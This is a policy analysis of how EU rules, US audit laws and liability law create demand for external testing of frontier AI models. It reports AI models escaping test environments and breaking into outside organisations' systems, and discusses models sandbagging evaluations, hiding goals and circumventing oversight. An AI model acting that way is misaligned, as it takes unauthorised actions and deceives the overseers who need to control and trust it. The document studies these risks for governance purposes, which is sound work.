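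But the Code does not clearly require tests of both capabilities and propensities. Signatories must evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" gives them a choice. They must define their levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities. A developer could therefore argue that its model is too weak to escape control, and spend little on finding out whether it would try. That argument is harder to make now than it was in 2025, because several developers have since reported that their models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Once a model clearly has the capability, its developer has to rely on safeguards or on evidence about how the model tends to behave, and getting that evidence requires alignment evaluations.

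### How a developer reaches a decision

Each signatory first writes a framework, a standing document that describes how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. The signatory runs lighter tests at chosen points during development, for example whenever training passes a certain amount of computing. It then does a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

A developer whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, would first write a scenario for the harm, such as a criminal gang using the model to disable a hospital network. Its staff would gather evidence that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, then test the model and work out how the gang could use the model's help to disable the network. From this they would estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The Code allows the estimate to be either a probability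 or a word such as "moderate".

The developer compares the result with risk tiers defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The comparison must include a safety margin in case the tests missed something or someone bypasses the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back or restrict the model, add protections such as monitoring or refusals, and assess the model again.

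As under the high-risk rules, the developer chooses its own threshold, but the Code calls for a detailed justification and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The justification goes into a model report, along with the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version.

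Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable replacement is about to appear. They must also update a report if something seriously undermines its justification. A serious incident involving a similar model can count, so one company's accident may create work for its competitors. These duties continue for as long as a model is on sale, which is unusual because buyers in the wider assurance market tend to lose interest after launch.

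### How good the tests must be

The Code requires more of evaluations than the high-risk rules do. A test must measure what it is meant to measure, give results that hold outside the laboratory and be reproducible by others. Signatories must draw out a model's full abilities, for instance with tools and more computing time, and must at least match the effort a likely attacker would make. They must also minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. Even a test of biological knowledge therefore involves alignment, because the testers need some reason to believe that the model is not concealing its abilities.

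Testing teams must have relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They must also have enough computing power, engineering support and access to the model, including, where appropriate, access to its internal activity and to a version with most of its safeguards removed. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests. External evaluators often get only limited access to models, so a developer that followed these terms fully would usually pay for better tests as well as more of them.

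Whether existing methods are enough depends on what counts as state of the art. The Code defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", where best practice is whatever developers of these models accept as the best available method. A signatory can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use the same one. It may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

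This standard demands a lot in applying known methods but creates only a weak duty to invent new ones. If the best available test for deception is unreliable, a developer can run it, allow for the uncertainty and proceed. The Code encourages signatories to advance the field and calls for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour, but it sets no research budget. When a university or a competitor publishes a much better test, however, signatories will eventually have to adopt it, and the improvement may be a reason to update an existing model report.

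### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and secure ways of handling information. They must not be financially dependent on the developer or under its control. Accepting a fee from the developer probably does not break this rule, since the Code mentions contractual safeguards for protecting independence. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer might struggle to meet it.

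The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous.

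For leading developers, this exception should mainly remove tests of smaller and cheaper models. A new flagship usually scores higher than its predecessor, and models from before July 2025 are now far too weak to serve as a reference for one. The developer must also know the reference model's inner details, so it can usually use only its own models. The exception could remove more tests if developers use benchmarks that are too easy, because two models that both get nearly full marks will look equally dangerous. To prevent this, the Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, but it also describes them as "light-weight".

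The second exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its model report why no outside evaluator took part.

This exception could in principle eliminate paid demand. The Code sets no minimum fee, so a developer could advertise terms that no serious evaluator would accept. Genuine shortages of evaluators are also likely, because few people both know about, say, biological weapons and have experience testing models. How often developers use the exception will depend mostly on how readily the AI Office accepts their explanations.

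Suppose a developer releases a flagship model and, a month later, a cheaper version that scores lower on every relevant benchmark. Without exceptions, each model would need an external evaluation for each of the four named risks, or eight in total. The first exception removes the four evaluations of the cheaper model. If the developer also finds no evaluator for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, three evaluations remain.

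The two exceptions can also combine. A developer that finds no external evaluator can still complete the full assessment and use that model as the reference for later ones. The later models could then avoid external evaluation too, as long as they were no more dangerous than the reference model.

Even a required evaluation may be unpaid, because a government institute or a charity could do it without charging for its time. Developers must still give evaluators the resources for the work. After release, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code protects these evaluators from retaliation and limits how long a developer can delay their findings, normally to 30 working days, but it does not require anyone to pay them. This part of the Code may therefore produce a good deal of useful testing that is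 not counted in figures for the assurance market.

### Who signed, and what outsiders can see

The Code's signatories include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, IBM and Cohere, according to AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the Commission's list. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty. The signatories have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to keep their readings of the Code consistent.

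OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already used external tests in their pre-release assessments and would have bought them without the Code. For them, compliance demand includes only what the Code adds, such as longer tests, deeper access or external evaluations of risks they would otherwise have checked alone. The effect could be larger at a developer that had never let outsiders test its models.

The public can see little of this work. Full model reports go to the AI Office. Developers must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Evaluators can decide whether to publish their own findings, within their confidentiality agreements. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared pre-release testing at eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek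 and Alibaba, with the Code's terms. Such comparisons rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so an outsider may not know whether a missing evaluation reflects an exception, a breach or an unpublished report.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models and order developers to reduce risks. The maximum fine is the same as for large companies under the high-risk rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which is probably far more than a set of external evaluations would cost. For these companies, unlike the small hiring vendor, the fine alone could justify the expense if they thought enforcement likely.

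On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported more than 30 recipients. Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright and training data rather than safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the figure of more than 30 for copyright questions, and reports that only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, similarly describes extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

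The safety questions bear directly on demand for outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders. A developer that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

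Enforcement soon became linked to a series of accidents. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, who warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

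In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, says the AI Office sent the companies information requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen named external evaluation as one of the subjects.

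Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, had found similar doubts in September. The text supports both readings. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and this exclusion seems to apply to a model that escapes from a test. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, and the Code applies to a model's whole life. If the narrower reading is adopted, developers will have a legal reason to buy assurance for the models they sell, but much less reason to buy it for those they use only internally.

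The AI Office also has few people to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe gives a slightly broader figure of 40 people working on AI safety, out of 140 in the whole office. A team that size would struggle to repeat many of the developers' tests itself, so the office has reason to buy help.

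### The AI Office as a buyer

In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for technical help with assessing systemic risks, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. Four of the tender's six lots match the risks named in the Code. A fifth covers wider harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes, and the sixth, according to the European Commission, covers the safety and security of AI agents.

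An equal split would give each lot €1.5 million. The total is smaller than Britain's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, but it is unusually well targeted. One entire lot covers loss of control. The customer wants to know whether a model is dangerous, whereas a developer also wants permission to sell it. A contractor can also reuse its methods on several companies' models.

The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a particular model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, allows the Commission to demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers it runs on. This access can go beyond what the developer's own employees have, and the Commission can require the developer to switch off logs that would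 show what the evaluators were doing. Few private clients would voluntarily grant an evaluator such terms.

When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible precaution, and a contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. But few organisations can test the most capable models, and the Code encourages developers to hire them. Selling evaluations to developers may therefore make it harder for a firm to work for the Commission, which gives firms that hope to do so a reason to turn developers down. Until more evaluators enter the field, demand from developers will partly reduce the supply available to the Commission, and vice versa. A developer that cannot find an evaluator could then use the Code's second exception.

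## What audits do American laws require of frontier developers?

Illinois is so far the only American state that requires developers of the most capable models to hire an outside auditor. The first audits are due in 2028. The auditor must determine whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its own published safety policy, not whether its models are safe. California and New York require developers to publish their policies but leave audits optional. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have outsiders judge developers' actual safety measures, but it was still in committee in September 2026.

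### The disclosure laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, set the pattern for these laws. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. (The computing threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act.) Each of these companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part, although it can comply by reporting that none did.

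New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same template. Neither law requires an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

Disclosure creates some demand for outside testing, though probably not much. A developer may hire evaluators to avoid the embarrassment of admitting it has none, especially if its competitors name theirs. But leading developers already published similar frameworks and used outside testers before SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The main change for them is that they can now be fined for breaking their promises.

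### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps the disclosure duties and adds a yearly audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, no earlier American law required audits of this kind.

The Act covers the same companies as SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Act's definitions and thresholds as close to those of California and New York. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliated companies' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation can qualify.

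The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias, inaccurate answers and most consumer harms, so the audit has almost nothing in common with the checks that a hiring vendor must make under EU law.

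From 1 January 2028, Illinois law will require each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days to comply. Developers must have a framework under Illinois law from the same day that they must have it audited, so an auditor hired early in 2028 would have only a short period to examine. By then, most of these companies will have followed a similar framework for two years under California's law.

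### What the auditor decides

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal use and misleading statements. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and explain why they happened. The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection come under other sections, so the audit need not address them directly.

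Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each release, staff will measure how much the model helps novices plan a biological attack. It also promises to add safeguards before release if novices with the model do more than 20% better than novices without it. The auditor would ask for the test records, check that the test took place before release, and compare the result with the threshold. If the result was 26%, the auditor would look for the extra safeguards and the decision to release the model with them. A missing test or an ignored result would be a material deviation.

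The auditor would not have to judge whether 20% was a sensible threshold, whether the novices resembled real attackers, or whether the model had deliberately underperformed on the test. Another outsider could repeat the test, try to defeat the safeguards and conclude that the model was dangerous, even though the developer had followed its framework exactly. A developer could also fail the audit for skipping a promised test on a harmless model.

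A compliance audit is therefore only as demanding as the developer's framework. The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but it only requires developers to describe their approach to each and sets no minimum. A company that promises little can easily pass its audit, so one that has promised outside tests for every model has an incentive to weaken that promise before 2028. The Act makes this harder by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days.

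The audit is closest to level 2 on the six-level scale, because the auditor mainly checks whether staff follow written procedures. It could still raise spending at levels 4 and 5, which cover tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment. A developer that knows an outsider will ask for the results is less free to cancel a promised test when a release date is close.

### Access, independence and publication

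The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Illinois General Assembly did not mention access to staff or models. An auditor could argue that assessing internal controls requires interviews, but it would be harder to argue that a right to see materials includes a right to test a model.

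Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The developer can still choose its auditor, and switch to another the next year, without a public body's approval. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could meet this condition by hiring a few specialists as contractors.

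Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe each redaction and give the reason for it. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, so officials will depend on the developer's judgement about what to remove, at least until they have grounds for a formal investigation.

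Having to publish an audit report may matter more than the fines. A developer that skips the audit, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, these amounts are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU's maximum for general-purpose models is 3%. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If a thorough audit cost more than $1 million, a company that cared only about the first fine would save money by skipping the audit. But its customers, insurers and competitors would notice that it had no report to publish.

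### Models used inside the company

The Illinois Act also covers models that a developer uses internally. The developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model will circumvent its oversight mechanisms. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks. The auditor has to check these duties because they are in Section 10.

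This is the part of the Act closest to alignment, because a developer cannot say much about whether its models circumvent oversight unless it runs alignment evaluations or studies records of how its agents behave at work. Illinois law is also clearer than EU law about models that have not gone on the market, since lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules cover them. However, the Act lets the developer choose the method and depth of the assessment. If a company's framework required only one automated test and a short summary, an auditor who found that the company had done both would have no deviation to report.

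The reporting rules are narrower still. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If an agent escaped a test and hacked another company, as an OpenAI agent did to Hugging Face, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control unless someone was hurt. It might have to report the incident under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. That category applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

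### Rules for auditors in California

In September 2026, California passed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires developers to buy an audit. The laws followed a summer in which several companies' agents escaped their test environments. MLex (2026) links the laws to legislators' growing reluctance to let AI companies evaluate themselves.

The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, the application requirements and the procedures for removing an IVO that performs badly. Applicants must show their expertise, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. IVOs may charge the companies they assess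 reasonable market rates.

The Act expressly allows developers to operate without an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer might still hire an IVO to satisfy a customer or prepare for a lawsuit, since an audit that follows a standard identified under the Act is relevant but not conclusive evidence in court.

An earlier version of the California bill would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced safety standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Auditors could have used the advanced standards to determine how safe a system ought to be, and developers could have earned a mark worth paying for. Under the signed version, the state sets criteria for the auditors, who propose their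 own benchmarks and methods. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns independent verification.

The second California law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date it will be illegal to sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must pay an annual fee, show their registration number in advertisements and sign a statement that each audit followed the rules. They may not negotiate for a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft also barred them from working for a client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that ban.

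Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements if they meet certain conditions, because a state board already regulates them. This may help accounting firms enter the market ahead of small technical groups.

Both laws prepare the supply of audits, but other laws would have to create the demand. On the present timetable, companies will spend 2027 preparing, the first compulsory audits will begin in 2028, and California's register may not open until a year after that. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit", and she may be right about new legislation.

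### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would create two tiers of developer, each with a different kind of outside check. Both tiers would include only companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

The lower tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The revenue threshold is far lower than in Illinois, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could qualify. These companies would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, a requirement worded almost identically to the one in the Illinois Act, but the federal auditor would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. The Commerce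 Department would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would stop developers from making their audits easy by promising almost nothing.

The upper tier consists of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would need continuous assessment by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department, with a report at least every six months, as well as the yearly audit. The IVO would have to judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the size and probability of both.

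In the earlier example, an IVO could object that the 20% threshold was too high, or that the test missed what a skilled attacker would do. The IVO would also have to consider how likely the model is to evade control, both in customers' hands and inside the company. There is no accepted way to estimate that probability or to weigh it against economic benefits, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Even so, someone outside the company would have to judge whether the alignment evaluations were good enough.

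The licensing rules give IVOs a reason to improve their methods. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the second case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. IVOs could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, so a small group that studies deception in models could sell its work without running a whole assessment. As in the EU, though, earlier contracts with developers might count against it.

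After each report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. For less urgent faults, the bill leaves the Commerce Department to decide by regulation when a developer must act on the recommendations, and the scheme's strength would depend heavily on that regulation.

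Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe $30 million, more than nearly any audit would cost. Illinois, by comparison, caps the penalty for a first offence at $1 million.

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their power over matters such as child protection, businesses' use of AI, and their own purchases of AI.

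The bill's ban on state laws would probably end the Illinois audit requirement and most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although states could cite the word "new" to argue that obligations already in force should survive. California's two September laws would be safer, because SB 813 is voluntary for developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. The ban has no expiry date. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the same two sponsors, limited the ban to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

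The federal bill would replace one state's compliance audit with a stronger national one and add the IVO assessments, but all demand for audits would then depend on a single statute and a single department. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, and if a later administration wrote weak rules, no state could fill the gap. Illinois has planned for a milder form of overlap, in which its emergency management agency can let developers comply through a federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

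OpenAI supports part of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the proposal for mandatory independent audits at a meeting with legislators in September 2026. The company had supported state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement of this kind. OpenAI would benefit commercially from having one set of rules instead of several, but its support is still useful evidence that a leading developer considers the cost of audits bearable.

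The bill's prospects are uncertain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still there in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committee approval would be only a first step. None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### How many audits these laws would sell

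The table sets out what each law requires from outsiders.

| Law | Status | What the outsider decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted | Nothing; the developer reports whether it used outside evaluators | No audit required |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Whether the developer followed Section 10 and its own framework | Yearly |
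| SB 813 (California) | Enacted; criteria for IVOs due by January 2028 | Whatever the client asks the IVO to assess | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | Bill | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | Bill | Also whether the safeguards are adequate | At least every six months |

No official list of the affected companies exists yet. Illinois will publish one after developers file their first disclosure statements, which are due from January 2027. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, expects the bill to cover a "handful of companies".

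OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the companies most likely to be covered by the Illinois Act. Microsoft and Amazon have enough revenue, and would qualify if either has trained a model of its own using more than 10^26 operations. A few Chinese and European developers might also qualify, though Illinois could find it difficult to enforce the law against a company with no American office. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so any count is a guess, but five to twelve companies is a reasonable range, which would mean five to twelve audits a year.

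The FRONTIER Act would require more assurance work for roughly the same companies. If five companies qualified and four of them were in the upper tier, they would need five audits and at least eight IVO reports a year, or at least 13 pieces of work. If twelve qualified and seven were in the upper tier, they would need twelve audits and at least fourteen reports, or at least 26 pieces of work.

No one has published a price for an audit of this kind. If each cost $2 million, an illustrative figure, ten Illinois audits would cost $20 million a year. That is about 4% of what Gartner expects companies worldwide to spend on AI governance software in 2026. Developers will probably spend more on preparing for the audits than on the auditors' fees, because their own staff must keep the records, run the promised tests and document every decision.

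With so few clients, there may be room for only three or four serious auditors. Each would depend on one or two developers for much of its income from this work, and would have little money to develop new methods. A firm that wanted to build better tests for deception, for example, would have to recover the cost from a few engagements a year. Under the Illinois Act, its client would have no legal need for the better test unless the client had already committed to it in its framework.

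## Does the fear of lawsuits pay for safety work?

The fear of lawsuits leads companies to fund work on harms that are common, easy to prove and small enough for them to compensate. It gives developers much less reason to study catastrophic risks, because no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. For example, after families sued over suicides they linked to chatbots, two companies added age checks, parental controls and product tests, but little that would count as alignment research. Lawyers can also use a company's own safety tests against it, so some companies may prefer not to run the tests or not to record the results.

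### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a company must pay if its failure to take reasonable care harmed someone. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which it is careless to leave out a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a $1 million filter would have removed a 20% chance of a $10 million injury. The expected harm was $2 million, so the company should have installed the filter.

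Courts rarely have such exact figures. They look at what competitors do, what standards recommend and what the company knew. Records of tests, audits and safety reviews help a company show that it behaved reasonably, so they can be worth buying even if they change nothing about the product.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay if a defect in its product injured someone, however careful the manufacturer was. This makes proof of good procedures less useful and removing the defect more useful. Care still matters somewhat, because many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking if a safer one was available at reasonable cost. In California, once a plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, which would be hard for a developer with no test results. Strict liability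 should therefore create more demand for product tests (level 3 of the scale) than for process certificates (level 2).

### How much precaution is worth buying

In the standard economic model of liability, a company adds its spending on precaution to the damages it expects to pay, and tries to make the total as small as possible. If x is the spending, p(x) the probability of harm at that level of spending, and D the damages, the company minimises:

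x + p(x) × D

The company spends on safety until the last dollar reduces expected damages by exactly one dollar. If the damages, D, equal the full harm, that amount of spending is also right for society.

But a company can't lose more than it owns. If its assets, A, are smaller than D, it minimises x + p(x) × A instead, and ignores the part of the harm it couldn't pay for. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof.

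Suppose research would cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 0.10% to 0.05%. The expected harm falls from $1 billion to $500 million, so the research is worth $500 million to society. For a developer that can lose at most $50 billion, the expected loss falls from $50 million to $25 million, so the research is worth only $25 million to the developer. If the research costs $100 million, it returns five times its cost to society but only a quarter of its cost to the developer.

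The gap is smaller for richer companies. A developer with $500 billion to lose would value the same research at $250 million and pay for it. But the example assumes the victims would certainly win in court. If they had only an even chance of proving their case, the research would be worth $12.5 million to the smaller developer.

Lawsuits over ordinary harms give a company a stronger incentive to invest in safety than lawsuits over catastrophes. If 50 families each won $5 million from a chatbot developer (an illustrative award), the developer would owe $250 million, which it could afford. A safeguard that halved the number of such cases would save it $125 million, five times what the smaller developer would gain from halving the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster.

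### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes strict liability for AI much clearer in Europe. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. According to Inside Privacy, this liability extends to AI and other software, and to psychological harm. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must pass matching national laws by 9 December.

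Many EU states looked likely to miss the deadline for writing the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found, less than four months before the deadline, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has turned it into national law, so victims in late states may have to wait for the new rights.

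Two of the directive's rules are directly relevant to demand for assurance. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can require it in an understandable form. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely but would face "excessive difficulties" in proving it because the case is so technically complex. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which Reed Smith suggests could make the presumptions easier to obtain.

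A company can rebut a presumption, but it needs evidence. A developer that kept records of how it tested a chatbot for dangerous medical advice could show them to the judge, whereas one that never ran the tests might lose for lack of evidence. Courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. For high-risk systems, the technical file that the AI Act requires may therefore also serve as a legal defence.

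The directive has a weaker connection to alignment research through the development risk defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If a model turned out to have a hidden goal that no known test could have revealed, its developer might use this defence in Germany, which is keeping it, but not in Finland, which has long excluded it. Each new method of finding hidden goals would make the defence harder to use, so developers would have to apply the method once it existed but would have a legal reason not to invent it.

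The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination by itself, so the job applicant whom the hiring software wrongly rejected could not use it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some discrimination claims easier to bring. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely, so such claims still depend mainly on national law.

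### The lawsuits over chatbots

Most of the important American cases concern suicide, self-harm and delusions. In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the motion for coordination on eight of them. Five of those eight concern deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old.

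The number of cases has grown quickly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported about two dozen in July, when plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 and litigation that could last years. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Chatbot conversations leave a written record, which helps families build a case. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

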